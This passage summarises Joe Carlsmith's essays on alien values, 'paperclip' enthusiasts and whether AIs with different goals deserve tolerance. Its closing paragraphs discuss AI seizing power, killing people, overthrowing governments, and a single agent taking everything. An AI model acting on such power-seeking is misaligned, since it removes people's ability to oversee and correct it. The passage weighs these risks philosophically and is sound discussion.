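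A reader of the essay raised the more hopeful possibility that civilisations with completely different goals could gain a lot from trade, because a detail that means nothing to one can be worth a great deal to the other. The reader's example was unconscious aliens, who might agree to run their computers in a way that produced joyful experience if we gave them something equally trivial in return. A squiggle maker might accept a similar offer from neighbours who cared about minds, and its universe would then be better than an empty one.

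### Judging others by the universe they would build

These calculations all rate an agent by the universe it would create if nobody could stop it. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says we should be wary of focusing on what an agent would do with that much power, whether the agent is an AI or a person. If small differences in values make people paperclippers to one another, few of our neighbours would create a universe we valued. One reader of the essay pointed out that population growth constantly adds people whose values differ from ours and who reduce our share of power, but doubted that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion.

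Carlsmith develops the point in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), where he separates two worries that people tend to confuse. One is that AIs will kill everyone, steal and overthrow governments. The other is that they will gain enough influence to fill the future with worthless things. To consider the second worry by itself, he imagines humans who like paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, and they buy paperclips with their own money and stack them in their gardens and garages. Most liberals would say that this is nobody else's business.

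The group's members then work harder and coordinate better than anyone else. Everybody gets richer as a result, and after some decades the group is on course to control most of the future's resources. Its members never break the law, and the rest of humanity keeps a very generous share of space to use as it prefers, but nearly all the galaxies still become paperclips. If the others kept 1% of the galaxies, used them perfectly, and value grew in proportion, this future would be worth 1 out of a possible 100, which is still far more than the present world is worth.

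Carlsmith prefers joy, beauty and love to paperclips, and he considers that loss a catastrophic waste. But he thinks it is a very different sort of problem from murder and justifies different responses. People may use force against someone who is trying to kill them, but they don't have the same right against a peaceful rival for uninhabited galaxies. He also notes that distant galaxies aren't "ours" in any meaningful sense.

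The choice of baseline affects how people should treat AIs that are not trying to seize power. If a low score for an AI's ideal universe were enough to justify coercing it, coercing a great many humans would be justified too. Carlsmith would tolerate AIs that respect other people's boundaries, and is unusually open to doing so even if they turn out not to be conscious. He would not tolerate murder, torture or slavery, even on someone's own property, and admits that the details would be hard to work out.

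Carlsmith's paperclip enthusiasts are safe neighbours only because he stipulates that they will keep obeying the law after they become dominant. Nobody can stipulate that about a real AI, and he accepts that AI could destroy the balance of power that lets people with different values live together. If one agent does take everything, laws and property will last only as long as it wants them to, and people will have to ask what its universe would be worth.
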